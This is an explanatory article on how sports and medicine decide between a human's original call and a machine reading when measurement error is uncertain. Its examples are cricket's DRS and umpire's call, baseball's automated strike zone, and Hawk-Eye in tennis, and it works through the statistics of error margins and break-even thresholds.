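# Machine evidence versus the original human call when measurement is uncertain

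## When a person and a machine disagree about a close call

Machines now check many decisions that people make by eye. Cameras plot where the ball went after a cricket umpire has ruled, software scores a mammogram that a radiologist has already read, and a laboratory measures the alcohol level of a driver whom a police officer suspected of being drunk. The original call is the decision the person made before the machine's answer came in. The machine output is the position, score, probability or label that the instrument or AI system reports. Where the two differ, someone must have decided beforehand which one counts. Simply going with the better instrument is a problem in close cases, because the machine makes errors too, and a small error is enough to reverse its answer.

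### An appeal at Lord's

In cricket, a bowler tries to hit the wicket, a set of three upright wooden stumps about 71 cm high and 23 cm across, with two small bails resting on top. A batter stands in front and defends the wicket with a bat. If the ball hits the wicket, the batter is out. Batters also wear thick leg pads, so without a rule against it they could block the ball with their legs.

Cricket's leg-before-wicket (lbw) law sets five conditions for giving a batter out. It is Law 36 in *Laws of Cricket 2017 Code 4th Edition* (2026), the current text from MCC, the London club that writes the game's laws. The delivery must be legal. If the ball bounces first, it must bounce in line with the wicket or on the off side, the side away from the batter's legs. It must not touch the bat before it touches the batter. It must strike the batter in line with the wicket, though the law relaxes this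 for a batter who made no genuine attempt to play a stroke. Finally, the ball would have hit the wicket if the batter had not been there. The umpire judges all of this from behind the opposite wicket, some 20 metres away, after seeing the delivery once at full speed.

When England played India at Lord's in London in July 2025, India's Mohammed Siraj bowled a ball that darted in and hit the pads of England's Joe Root. Root had scored 36, according to Rediff's *Root gets reprieve, Gavaskar slams umpiring* (2025). The Indian players appealed, and the umpire, Paul Reiffel, ruled Root not out. India then asked for a review under the Decision Review System (DRS), cricket's procedure for checking umpires' decisions with technology. Ball tracking showed that the ball had bounced in line, struck Root in line, and would have clipped the top of leg stump, the stump nearest the batter's legs.

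The machine's best estimate was that the ball would have hit the stumps, but the umpire had given Root not out, and he stayed in. Under a rule called umpire's call, the on-field decision stands when ball tracking shows a marginal result.

The Indian side was furious. Rediff called the decision an "umpiring howler", and Wisden's *List of DRS reviews and overturned decisions so far* (2025) records that the former India captain Anil Kumble complained on commentary that Reiffel's policy seemed to be "Anything close, not out." Wisden's *Why DRS has umpire's call* defends the rule on the grounds that the system exists "to eradicate the howler, not to re-umpire the game." Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a howler. According to the tracking evidence, Reiffel was wrong by a small distance, but he may have been right, because Root's pad stopped the ball and nobody can know where it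 would have gone.

### Override, yield or inform

Earlier in the same innings, Siraj had hit another England batter, Ollie Pope, on the front pad. Reiffel gave that not out too, because the ball seemed to be drifting past the leg side of the wicket. Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, showed it clearly hitting the top of middle and leg stumps, and the decision changed to out. The machine output overrode the original call for Pope but not for Root, although the bowler, umpire and technology were the same in both appeals.

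A machine output can also inform a person who then decides. The International Cricket Council (ICC) playing conditions for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup provide for this when the ball hits the batter before bouncing but would have bounced on its way to the wicket. In that case, the camera footage gives no basis for working out how high the ball would have risen after the bounce. The third umpire, who watches replays away from the field, tells the on-field umpire what tracking shows about the ball's sideways line but does not comment on its height. The on-field umpire then judges the height and makes the decision.

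On paper, every DRS review works in this third way. Under the ICC conditions, the on-field umpire makes the final decision, using the third umpire's information and his or her own memory of the incident. But for lbw, the same conditions also specify which tracking results allow an out, so after a result like Pope's the umpire has almost nothing left to decide. A machine's real role is best judged by how much freedom the rule leaves the person afterwards, regardless of who formally makes the decision.

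Most reviews don't change the original decision. Wisden listed 40 reviews in the England–India series up to that point, including catches as well as lbw appeals, and 11 changed the decision. This rate doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong, because players choose which decisions to challenge.

### Error, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Statistical terms can describe the difference between Pope and Root exactly. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose the machine estimates how far the ball overlaps the outer stump, so that plus 4 mm means a thin contact and minus 4 mm means a near miss.

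Measurement error is the reading minus the true value. If the machine reports that the ball would have hit by 4 mm, a reading of plus 4 mm, and it would really have missed by 1 mm, the error is 5 mm.

The standard deviation describes how widely readings scatter. Suppose the system tracked the same ball a thousand times and the readings had a standard deviation of 5 mm. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of the readings would fall within 5 mm of their average and about 95% within 10 mm. A single reading of plus 4 mm is therefore compatible with true values from roughly minus 6 to plus 14 mm. That range is the measurement uncertainty, and here it includes both a hit and a miss. A reading of plus 40 mm has the same uncertainty, but everything from 30 to 50 mm is a hit. A misaligned camera might also shift every reading 8 mm to the left, and the standard deviation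 would not reveal this error because the scatter would stay the same.

A threshold is the value at which the answer changes. In the stump example it is 0 mm. Laws and clinics also set thresholds, and some forensic laboratories leave a margin, called a guard band, between the legal limit and the reading at which they act.

A threshold that turns readings into yes or no can produce two kinds of mistake. Suppose that in 100 lbw appeals, 40 balls would have hit the wicket and 60 would have missed, and the machine reports a hit for 38 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. The 3 wrongly reported hits are false positives, and the 2 hits it failed to report are false negatives. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the rule required an overlap of at least 5 mm, false positives might fall from 3 to 1 while false negatives rose from 2 to 6. Whether that is an improvement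 depends on how serious each mistake is. In cricket, a false positive wrongly ends a batter's innings. In breast screening, it brings a healthy woman back for tests, whereas a false negative leaves a cancer untreated.

In this example the machine is right in 95 of 100 appeals at the original threshold, but its mistakes, apart from outright faults, cluster near that threshold. If all 5 fell among the 10 closest appeals, the machine would be right in 5 of those 10, no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is therefore a weak reason to prefer it to an umpire on the calls people actually dispute, although umpires also do worst on close calls.

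### Measuring, predicting, classifying and interpreting

Words like "error" and "mistake" suit some questions better than others, and people often speak of "the technology" as if it were always used to answer the same kind of question.

Where a tennis ball bounced is a question of measurement, because the ball landed in a definite place that a better instrument could locate. On a clay court, it even leaves a mark. The machine's error is the distance between its estimate of where the ball landed and the actual spot.

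When a batter blocks a cricket ball, there is no actual path beyond that point to compare with the machine's prediction. MCC instructs umpires to assume that the ball's path before it hit the batter would have continued afterwards. The machine extends that path, and any error in direction grows with distance. An error of 0.2 degrees shifts the predicted position by about 7 mm after 2 metres and more than 10 mm after 3. The ICC conditions partly allow for this by letting a not-out decision stand when the ball struck the batter 3 metres or more from the stumps, even if tracking shows the ball hitting them squarely. Testers can check such predictions only on balls that nobody blocked. An unplanned check came in 2016, when a ball from Australia's Josh Hazlewood hit the stumps of the South African batter AB de Villiers, although Hawk-Eye's projection showed it passing over them.

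A system that reads mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, assigns each image to a category, usually by scoring it. If the score is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and somebody has set the threshold at 0.6, the system recommends calling the woman back. A biopsy can then show whether she has cancer. When the clinic sends a woman home, a missed cancer is discovered only through a later scan or illness, so false negatives are found last. Double reading, in which two radiologists examine the same images, is one way to catch some of them sooner.

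Deciding whether a footballer handled the ball deliberately requires interpreting a rule. Cricket has a similar rule. Under Law 37, the batter facing the bowler is out if he or she "wilfully strikes the ball with a hand not holding the bat". Even when cameras locate the hand to the millimetre, umpires must still judge whether the strike was wilful. Two umpires may agree on every frame of the replay and reach different verdicts, and no standard deviation describes that disagreement. Lawmakers can sometimes remove such a question by rewriting the rule. The lbw law of 1774 applied to batters who stopped the ball on purpose, so umpires had to guess at their intentions. The 1788 version dropped the test of intent.

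A single lbw appeal can involve all four tasks. Where the ball bounced and where it struck the pad are measurements. Its path from there to the wicket is a prediction. Whether it brushed the bat first is a classification problem, which the third umpire settles partly by checking a sound trace for a spike. Whether the batter made a genuine attempt to play a stroke is a matter of interpretation. For that, the ICC conditions rely on the on-field umpire's view, and if that umpire reports no view, the third umpire presumes the attempt was genuine.

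Rule-makers do not always respect these boundaries. Cricket allows for a marginal result at the pad and at the wicket, but not where the ball bounced. If tracking puts the centre of the ball even slightly inside the line, the ball counts as in. Joe Root was given out after such a call in a 2024 match in Ranchi, India. *Was Joe Root unlucky to be given out by DRS* (2024) defends the difference by arguing that the bounce has already happened, while the two later steps have a 2% margin of error, a figure it attributes to broadcasters. This is only partly convincing, because the impact on the pad has also already happened, and cameras locate both the bounce and the impact with some error. The 2% figure is also ambiguous, since it could mean that 2 decisions in 100 are wrong or that positions are off by 2% of some length.

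### What happens inside the margin

A rule that takes measurement uncertainty seriously marks out a margin, a zone around the threshold in which it does not treat the machine output as decisive. It then needs a default outcome for the cases that fall inside. There are four to choose from:

- **The original call stands.** Root bats on because Reiffel had said not out.
- **The machine's best estimate wins.** At a 2007 tennis tournament in Dubai, Hawk-Eye put a ball that the umpire had called out 3 mm inside the line, and it counted as in.
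- **One party gets the benefit of the doubt.** If replays cannot show whether a cricket ball reached the boundary, the batting side does not get the boundary.
- **Another person decides.** A third radiologist settles a disagreement between two colleagues over a mammogram.

None of the four rules is neutral between the parties. Wisden considers what would happen if cricket moved from the first to the second and gave out every batter when ball tracking showed the ball hitting the stumps, provided the other conditions were met. Every marginal not-out, including Root's, would become an out. No decision would change the other way, because a batter whom the umpire has given out to a ball that just clips the stumps is out under either rule. Bowlers would gain a significant advantage without any change in the cameras' accuracy.

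## Establishing what the machine measures and how far it can be wrong

The width of the margin should depend on how far the machine can be wrong, which can only be judged against a right answer. Some rules don't define one that a camera can use. A rule-maker therefore has to compare what the instrument measures with what the rule specifies, and then convert the manufacturer's advertised accuracy into a measurement uncertainty.

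### Baseball's two strike zones

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher crouching behind home plate, a five-sided slab. If the batter does not swing, an umpire behind the catcher decides whether the ball went through the strike zone, an imaginary region above the plate. The pitch is a strike if it did and a ball otherwise. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

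Major League Baseball (MLB) defines the strike zone in its rulebook by the batter's body. The zone runs from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, measured when the batter is in his stance and ready to swing. This makes it a solid box over the plate, and a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball crosses any part of the box.

Although this looks precise enough to program, MLB spent seven years testing versions of its Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), which judges pitches by camera tracking, before introducing it in every regular-season game in 2026. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces the design decisions through league documents, press reports, and interviews with league executives and fans.

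ABS now enforces a strike zone that is a flat, upright rectangle across the middle of the plate. It is 17 inches (43 cm) wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. For a batter 183 cm tall, that is 49 to 98 cm above the ground, however deeply he crouches.

MLB stopped using the batter's stance to set the strike zone because it could not track stance reliably. In a 2023 trial, it set the bottom of the zone at the bend of the back knee and the top 8 inches above the midpoint of the hips. The league dropped this version, partly because the tracking data had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, and switched to standing height, which does not change from one pitch to the next.

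MLB chose the percentages to make games livelier, and the rulebook gives no reason to prefer 53.5% to 54%. MLB tried setting the top of the zone between 51% and 56% of a batter's height, hoping to reduce both strikeouts and walks so that batters would hit more balls into play. Shrinking the zone reduced strikeouts but added walks. The final setting slightly lowered the strikeout rate and made the zone a little smaller than the one umpires had been calling.

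MLB flattened the box because of curveballs, which drop steeply as they cross the plate. A curveball can clip the bottom front edge of the box and be well below it a moment later. Under the rulebook that pitch is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. Players complained when the 2019 trials used the full box. MLB switched to a flat zone and moved it from the front of the plate to the middle, after asking umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. One executive said umpires had warned that calling such curveballs strikes would "lose the integrity of the system".

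The plate is 17 inches from front to back, so a curveball falling at 10 degrees drops about 1.5 inches between the front edge and the middle. League officials put the typical tracking error of ABS at about a sixth of an inch. For this pitch, moving the strike zone rectangle from the front edge to the middle changes the measured height by roughly nine times the typical tracking error, and better cameras would not help decide where the rectangle should go.

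MLB's treatment of curveballs resembles a much older proposal by Collins and Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), they distinguished systematic errors, which repeat in the same direction, from random ones. They argued that a machine should reproduce human umpires' systematic errors and reduce only the random ones, so that the game changes as little as possible. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that the enforcement technology "itself constitutes what the rule is".

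Once an ABS ruling is final, a pitcher gains nothing from having clipped the front of the rulebook box. But ABS can still be wrong by its own definition, because a pitch that misses the rectangle by 2 mm may appear to touch it. Testing the cameras would reveal that kind of error, but not whether the league had drawn the right rectangle. Scores for human umpires also depend on which zone is used. The website Umpire Scorecards rated individual MLB umpires between 91% and 96% accurate in 2025, but if such a score uses a flat zone, an umpire who applies the rulebook correctly to a dropping curveball loses marks.

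MLB also had to decide how often to use the machine. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred a challenge system, in which umpires call every pitch and teams can appeal some calls to ABS. Another 38% wanted umpires alone, and 8% wanted ABS to make every call. The figures for fans were 47%, 30% and 23%. Wang and colleagues link the preference for challenges to the skills that a challenge system preserves, especially framing, which means catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike.

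### What changed when Korea automated every call

Since 2024, a machine has made every ball-strike call in the Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), South Korea's top league, and teams cannot challenge it. This was the option that MLB's players liked least. In *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, Cho and Lee (2026) used 1.2 million pitches from 2021 to 2026 to separate two effects of the KBO's switch. The machine ended umpires' discretion, their habit of calling the same pitch differently in different situations. It also imposed a strike zone with a different shape from the one umpires had called on average.

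Umpires' discretion had mattered most near the edge of the zone. On pitches within 5.5 cm of the boundary, they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the count strongly favoured the batter, for example at three balls and no strikes, and 6.7 points less likely to call one when the batter already had two strikes. Both habits disappeared when the machine made the calls.

Framing also lost its value under the machine, where the differences between catchers looked like noise. Under human umpires, a catcher's framing results in half of a season's games had predicted his results in the other half, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.81. Umpires had also called strikes about 1.5 percentage points less often against star batters on similar pitches, though this estimate shrinks when the analysis groups pitch locations more coarsely. Cho and Lee found no bias towards home teams.

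The zone's new shape gave some players more called strikes and others fewer. Umpires had barely adjusted the top of the zone for height, placing it about 102 cm above the ground for the shortest batters and 105 cm for the tallest. The machine's zone scales with height and reaches 110 cm for the tallest group. The chance of a strike call rose by 13.9 percentage points for pitches in the zone's top third and fell by 15.2 points for those just below the zone, although umpires had already begun to call fewer low strikes before 2024. The largest change came when left-handed pitchers faced left-handed batters. The share of pitches called strikes just off the side of the zone nearer the batter rose from 21.5% to 42.2% in those matchups.

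These large changes in calls had little effect on results. The new zone added only about one strike in every 23 turns at bat, even for left-handers facing left-handers. An extra 10 cm of height had no detectable effect on how often a batter reached two strikes or three balls, and the data rule out effects much above 2 percentage points. Good framing had been worth about 4.5 runs a season to a catcher one standard deviation above average, and the star batters' advantage about one run. Few pitches land in the disputed areas, and batters swing at many of those that do. Pitchers still adapted, and the share of high pitches rose from 30.2% in 2023 to 34.6% in 2024, although right-handers had started throwing higher before the machine arrived. Cho and Lee detected no change in when batters swing.

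The KBO switched every game at once, which left no games under human umpires for comparison. This matters less for the calls than for the results, because the league's other rule changes in those years, such as larger bases, don't affect whether a pitch is a strike.

Korea's experience complicates the idea of copying umpires' systematic errors. Umpires favour batters who already have two strikes as systematically as they refuse to call low curveballs strikes, so a faithful copy would include both habits. MLB built the curveball habit into ABS but not the two-strike habit. That may be a sensible choice, but it doesn't follow from the principle of copying systematic errors.

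Even a small gap in a definition can matter. The Korean rules also give the zone's dimensions but do not specify whether a ball that only partly overlaps it is a strike, so Cho and Lee had to work this out from the calls. Their reconstruction matches 98.6% of the machine's decisions if any contact with the zone counts, but 93.0% if the whole ball must be inside.

### From an advertised average to a range of errors

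Tennis has a simpler rule, since a ball is in if it touches the line. The question is how much to trust a reading of a few millimetres. Hawk-Eye used to advertise a mean error of 3.6 mm in tennis, but individual errors can be larger than the mean. Calculating the measurement uncertainty requires the standard deviation, and the value implied by the 3.6 mm figure depends on what the company averaged.

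Suppose 3.6 mm is the average size of the error across the line, regardless of whether each error was towards the court or away from it. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The standard deviation is then 3.6 / 0.80 = 4.5 mm, and about 95% of errors are within 1.96 standard deviations, or roughly 9 mm, of zero.

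The company might instead have averaged the straight-line distance between the calculated landing point and the true one. That distance includes error along the line, which doesn't affect whether the ball is called in or out. If the errors in the two directions are independent and have the same spread, the average distance is the standard deviation in either direction multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25. The standard deviation across the line is then only 2.9 mm, and 95% of errors fall within 5.6 mm.

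For a ball measured 7 mm inside the line, the first reading of the figure gives a range from 2 mm out to 16 mm in, and the second gives a range from about 1 mm to 13 mm in. The same advertised number therefore leaves it uncertain whether the ball was in under the first reading, but is fairly firm evidence that it was in under the second. Such figures can also have other meanings. MLB's figure for ABS, for instance, is a median.

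| What "3.6 mm" might mean | Standard deviation across the line | 95% of errors fall within |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error across the line | 4.5 mm | 8.8 mm |
| Average distance on the court surface | 2.9 mm | 5.6 mm |
| Median absolute error across the line | 5.3 mm | 10.5 mm |
| Limit that contains 95% of errors | 1.8 mm | 3.6 mm |

The maker also has to describe the shots behind the average. If the average error is 3 mm for 90% of shots and 9 mm for the other 10%, the overall average is 3.6 mm, but anyone judging a shot in the smaller group would need a margin about three times as wide as for the rest. The Conversation makes the same point about Hawk-Eye, that an average means little without details of the tests and the distribution of errors.

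One reason to expect such differences is that balls land at different angles. If the system misjudges a ball's height by 1 mm, the calculated landing point moves by 1 mm when the ball comes down at 45 degrees, and by almost 6 mm at 10 degrees. The mathematics website QEDcat considers Hawk-Eye very accurate in general, but argues for this reason that it could be wrong by centimetres on a very shallow shot.

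### The dispute over Hawk-Eye's errors

In the 2007 Wimbledon men's final, a line official called a shot by Rafael Nadal out. Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball touching the baseline by 1 mm. His opponent, Roger Federer, asked the umpire whether the machine could be turned off. In its analysis of the call, the company behind Hawk-Eye said that the ball was likely 1 mm in, but that it could not prove this conclusively.

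Collins and Evans took up the case the following year. They relied on public sources because they had obtained little information from the company. They derived the 4.5 mm standard deviation by treating 3.6 mm as the average absolute error and assuming a normal curve. One error in 20 would then exceed 9 mm, and one in 100 would exceed 11.7 mm. They presented these as "as if" calculations and attached 18 questions for the company, including whether it had measured the distribution of its errors.

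They also suspected that errors are larger along the ball's direction of travel. A fast drive crosses the baseline almost at right angles, so an error along the ball's path directly affects the call. If the same drive lands near a sideline, that error runs mostly parallel to the line and hardly matters. A single standard deviation for the whole court would then be too small for baseline calls and too large for sideline calls.

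They also objected that Hawk-Eye compares a calculated ball with a calculated line. The real line is paint on grass and the real ball is furry, so neither has an edge that anyone can define to the nearest millimetre. In their view, "1 mm in" is exact only inside the computer's model of the court.

Hawk-Eye rejected the criticism. *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (Lippe and Kerschbaumer, 2008) reported that its inventor, Paul Hawkins, called the questioning of its accuracy "simply poor journalism" and pointed to thousands of tests. According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?*, the company objected more specifically that the system's errors do not follow a normal distribution. The Cardiff researchers answered that they could not use another distribution unless the company told them more, but Hawk-Eye did not publish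 the details. Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* lists an open letter to Hawkins and his reply.

Tests by the International Tennis Federation (ITF), which approves line-calling systems, give some support to the company's objection. In 2008 the ITF failed any system that made a single error above 10 mm, and it normally tested 100 to 120 bounces. If a system's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, about 2.7% would exceed 10 mm, and the system would get through 100 bounces without such an error only about once in 15 attempts. Hawk-Eye passed, so its errors under test conditions were probably less spread out than Collins and Evans calculated.

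Still, the dispute may have had more to do with the 3.6 mm figure than with the normal curve. Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) gives a mean error of 2.6 mm for the ITF's tests in 2006. If this is an average across the line, the standard deviation is about 3.3 mm, and a system with normally distributed errors would pass a 100-bounce test about four times in five. Either way, a reading of 1 mm is far too small to settle whether Nadal's ball was in.

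Hawkins also said that the system had made the right call every time in tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few test balls land close to the line. The ITF told Collins and Evans that only about 10% of test bounces land within 5 mm of it, or about 10 balls in a typical evaluation. Even if the system called all 10 correctly, its true error rate on such balls could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The ITF also tolerated some wrong calls in that zone. If a ball landed 4 mm out and the system put it 2 mm in, the system could still pass, because the error was only 6 mm.

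Later figures are smaller but no clearer. The Conversation reports that Hawk-Eye later claimed an average error of 2.2 mm, and *Fault or future* (2025), an article by the law firm Burges Salmon about that year's Wimbledon, repeats this number as an "accuracy margin". If 2.2 mm is the average error across the line, 95% of errors in that direction would fall within 5.4 mm. They would fall within 3.4 mm if it is instead the average distance on the court between the measured and true positions. *Video Assistant Referee VAR judgement versus measurement* (2020) still described the errors of tennis line-calling as "unknown" for close calls. Collins and Evans also wanted broadcasters to display the uncertainty, but somebody must first work out how large it is.

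### Why a predicted path is less certain than a bounce

Even for a tennis bounce, Hawk-Eye has to calculate where the ball touched the court from the ball's path. To build that path, it finds the centre of the ball in images from up to ten cameras, combines the views into three-dimensional positions, and joins the positions together. The cameras follow the ball almost to the ground, so the system has only a short part of the path to estimate. In an lbw appeal, it may have to predict a metre or more of flight beyond the batter's pad.

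A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the cameras locate a ball at two points a distance *d* apart, and each position has an independent sideways error with standard deviation *σ*. If the system draws a straight line through the two points and extends it by a distance *L*, the standard deviation at the far end is

*σ* × √((1 + *L*/*d*)² + (*L*/*d*)²).

With 2 metres of observed flight and 2 metres of prediction, the uncertainty in the predicted position is 2.2*σ*. With only half a metre of observed flight, it is 6.4*σ*. Halfway between the two observed points, the uncertainty is 0.7*σ*. Real systems use more than two images and allow for curved paths, so the exact factors differ, but the uncertainty is always greatest when a short observed path is followed by a long prediction.

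Hawk-Eye's cricket figures fit this pattern. In *HawkEye maths, please help!!!*, forum user jzfredricks (2011) quoted a company document giving an accuracy of 2.6 mm for the bounce and for the impact on the pad. For the predicted position at the stumps, the document gave an average error of 5 mm and a limit of 15 mm in "normal" cases. If the 5 mm is an average absolute error in one direction and the errors are normally distributed, 95% of them fall within about 12 mm.

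In an interview that Collins and Evans quote, Hawkins described how the company tested its predictions. A bowling machine delivered thousands of balls with no batter in the way. The testers cut the camera feeds about 2 metres before the stumps, let the system predict the rest, and compared the prediction with where the ball actually hit. The predictions were accurate to within about 5 mm. In a later interview, Hawkins said they are still accurate to within 20 mm when the ball reaches the pad very soon after bouncing. The system needed 1 to 2 feet (30 to 60 cm) of flight after the bounce, and with less than that the company did not offer broadcasters a replay.

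According to the Mail & Guardian, the former Australian fast bowler Dennis Lillee objected that no camera can tell whether a ball will skid or hit a crack in the pitch. Hawkins replied that the system does not need to predict this, because it tracks what the ball does after the bounce, whatever the cause. His reply is convincing when the cameras have recorded enough of the flight after the bounce, but less so when the ball hits the pad almost immediately after bouncing.

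The prediction also doesn't cover whether a bail would fall. Collins and Evans point out that when a ball reaches the stumps, the wicket counts as broken only if a bail falls, and a ball that barely grazes a stump sometimes leaves both bails in place. Whether one falls can depend on how firmly it sits in its groove or whether the wood is wet. An overlap of 1 mm reported by a tracking system is a geometric result, which is close to what the umpire has to decide but not identical.

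### What independent accreditation tests

A buyer who cannot get the distribution of errors from a manufacturer can look for an outside test. Of these sports, tennis has the most developed one. The ITF's current rules, *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), require a system to be accurate, reliable, practical for officials, and suitable for the full range of playing conditions.

Accuracy tests need a more accurate instrument than the one under test. The ITF uses calibrated high-speed video to measure each true landing point to the nearest millimetre. It does not rely on the mark the ball leaves, and an earlier version of its rules used marks only to help choose which bounces to analyse. The mark may be too large on clay, where the ball can push aside particles it never touched, and too small on a hard court, where the ball may at first press too lightly to leave a trace. In a 2007 challenge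 on a hard court in Dubai, Nadal protested that the mark was outside the line, but the ball could have touched the line even if the mark was out.

For an accuracy test, a ball cannon usually stands 3 to 5 metres from the landing spot. The testers need at least 10 bounces at each of at least five places on the court, all within 100 mm of the outer edge of the line. They record how often the system tracks the ball and how often it makes the right call within the permitted tolerance. For systems seeking the top grade, they also record the average absolute error at each place and the largest single error. Because the ITF measures distance from the line, its average error is one-dimensional, so one can convert it into a standard deviation without guessing.

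The system must then work in real play. Players first act out set situations and play matches. The system then runs in the background at a tournament while officials make the calls, and in the last stage it makes live decisions. Systems that call every ball also undergo a reliability audit, in which the ITF compares the system's record of every bounce with match video. Auditors count missed balls and wrong calls, but only calls that were clearly wrong. The audit can therefore detect when a system loses track of the ball, but it cannot show how often the system errs by 3 mm. The cannon tests remain the main evidence for errors that small.

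Since July 2025 the ITF has graded electronic line calling systems Gold, Silver or Bronze, with Gold intended for elite events such as the Grand Slams (*New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems*, 2025). The ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* lists Hawk-Eye as Gold on hard, grass and clay courts. Silver and Bronze systems must handle at least three balls within 25 mm of the line at each test location, but their tests do not include the average or largest error. A tournament using a Silver or Bronze system therefore knows that the system met the standard, but lacks the error figure it would need to set a margin.

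A grade applies only to the equipment and software that the ITF tested. The manufacturer must report changes that could affect performance, such as moving cameras or revising the software, and the ITF can repeat the tests. A system loses its grade if it accumulates three unresolved failures in later monitoring. The ITF warns that it cannot test every situation and strongly recommends that tournaments check a system at their own venue, if possible in the weather and light in which they will use it.

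## Calculating when the machine should overturn the call

The rule for overturning a call has to weigh the machine's reading against the human call it would replace, so the machine's standard deviation alone is not enough to set a margin. A camera that is typically 5 mm off may still be a far better guide than a person who is typically 40 mm off. Probability theory gives an exact answer under simple assumptions, and baseball now has enough data to provide realistic estimates for the calculation.

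### The rule that makes the fewest mistakes

A line judge has called a tennis ball out, and the camera system shows it 2 mm in. Five assumptions make the problem easy to solve:

- Balls land evenly on both sides of the line in the narrow strip where the camera could be wrong.
- The camera's errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, with standard deviation *s*.
- The judge is right with the same probability, *a*, wherever the ball lands.
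- The judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the camera's.
- Overturning a correct call is exactly as bad as leaving a wrong one.

Suppose *s* is 4 mm and *a* is 75%. Of 1,000 balls that the camera shows 2 mm in, about 691 are in and 309 are out. The judge wrongly calls 173 of the 691 out and rightly calls 232 of the 309 out. So 57% of the judge's out calls on these balls are correct, and the call should stand, even though the camera's best estimate is that the ball was in. If the reading is 3 mm, about 773 balls are in and 227 are out. The judge's out calls are then wrong 193 times and right 170 times, so the call should be overturned.

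The general rule uses the function Φ(*z*), the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Among balls that the camera shows a distance *x* inside the line, a share Φ(*x*/*s*) really are in. The judge's wrong out calls make up (1 − *a*) × Φ(*x*/*s*) of these balls, and the correct ones make up *a* × (1 − Φ(*x*/*s*)). The wrong calls outnumber the correct ones when

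Φ(*x*/*s*) > *a*.

For a judge who is right 75% of the time, this means overturning the call when *x* is more than 0.67*s*, or 2.7 mm in the example. The threshold rises to 1.28*s* for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 2.33*s* for one who is right 99% of the time. If the judge is only guessing, the threshold is zero, and any camera reading against the call should overturn it, however small.

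### How accurate umpires are at the edge

A person's overall accuracy can be misleading in this formula. MLB's *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026) says umpires call roughly 94% of pitches correctly. With *a* at 94% and a machine standard deviation of 0.2 inch (5 mm), the formula would have ABS overturn a call only when the pitch is more than 0.31 inch on the other side of the edge.

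That threshold is much too high, because the 94% includes pitches so far from the edge that almost anyone would call them correctly. The formula should use the umpire's accuracy on pitches as close as the one in dispute.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, provide a way to estimate it. They analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 on which the batter did not swing. For pitches within 3 inches of an edge, they fitted a curve to the probability of a strike call:

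P(strike call) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*w*)).

Here *d* is how far inside the edge the pitch was, and *w* is the transition width, or how gradually calls change from ball to strike. The full model also allows for an umpires' boundary slightly inside or outside the ABS edge and adjusts for the count and other circumstances. In 2026 the transition width was 0.82 inch for four-seam fastballs, the standard fast pitch, and between 0.82 and 0.94 inch for the other five pitch types.

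With a width of 0.82 inch and a boundary exactly at the edge, an umpire is right 92% of the time on a pitch 2 inches from the edge, 77% at 1 inch, 65% at half an inch and 53% at a tenth of an inch. If pitches are spread evenly, the curve implies that umpires miscall about 18% of pitches within 3 inches of the edge. Lee and colleagues recorded a rate of 19.9% for four-seam fastballs in 2026, so the simplified curve slightly overstates umpires' accuracy.

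The machine's own tracking error has little effect on this measurement of umpires. The curve's spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 inches, so removing a tracking error of 0.2 inch would narrow the transition width only from 0.82 to 0.81 inch.

The standard deviation of 0.2 inch is an estimate. MLB's figure of about a sixth of an inch implies 0.25 inch if it is a median, or 0.21 inch if it is an average absolute error in one direction. *Confidence in ABS*, a blog post by jorgenswest, cites two more league figures from The Athletic, which put 95% of readings within 0.39 inch of the true location and 99% within 0.48 inch. These imply standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.19 inch if they describe error in one direction, but only about 0.16 inch in any one direction if they describe straight-line distance in the plane of the strike zone.

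### The break-even reading

Suppose the umpire has called a ball and ABS shows the pitch a distance *x* inside the zone. Based on the reading alone, the pitch's true position follows a normal curve centred on *x*. To account for the umpire's call, we multiply the curve's height at each position *d* by the probability that an umpire would call a ball there, 1 / (1 + e^(*d*/*w*)). The probability that the pitch was a strike is the fraction of the area under the resulting curve that lies inside the zone.

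The umpire's call shifts the curve towards the outside. At one particular reading, the shifted curve is exactly symmetrical about the edge, and ball and strike are equally likely. That break-even reading is

*x* = *s*² / (2*w*).

With *s* at 0.2 inch and *w* at 0.82 inch, the threshold for overturning the call is 0.024 inch, or 0.6 mm. Above that, overturning is more likely to be right than wrong.

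| ABS reading inside the zone | Chance of a strike from the reading alone | Chance of a strike after the umpire called a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 inch | 55% | 50% |
| 0.05 inch | 60% | 55% |
| 0.1 inch | 69% | 65% |
| 0.2 inch | 84% | 81% |
| 0.3 inch | 93% | 91% |
| 0.4 inch | 98% | 97% |
| 0.5 inch | 99% | 99% |

At a tenth of an inch from the edge of the strike zone, ABS is a fairly poor guide, but the umpire's call is close to a coin toss, so it barely changes the odds that the pitch was a strike.

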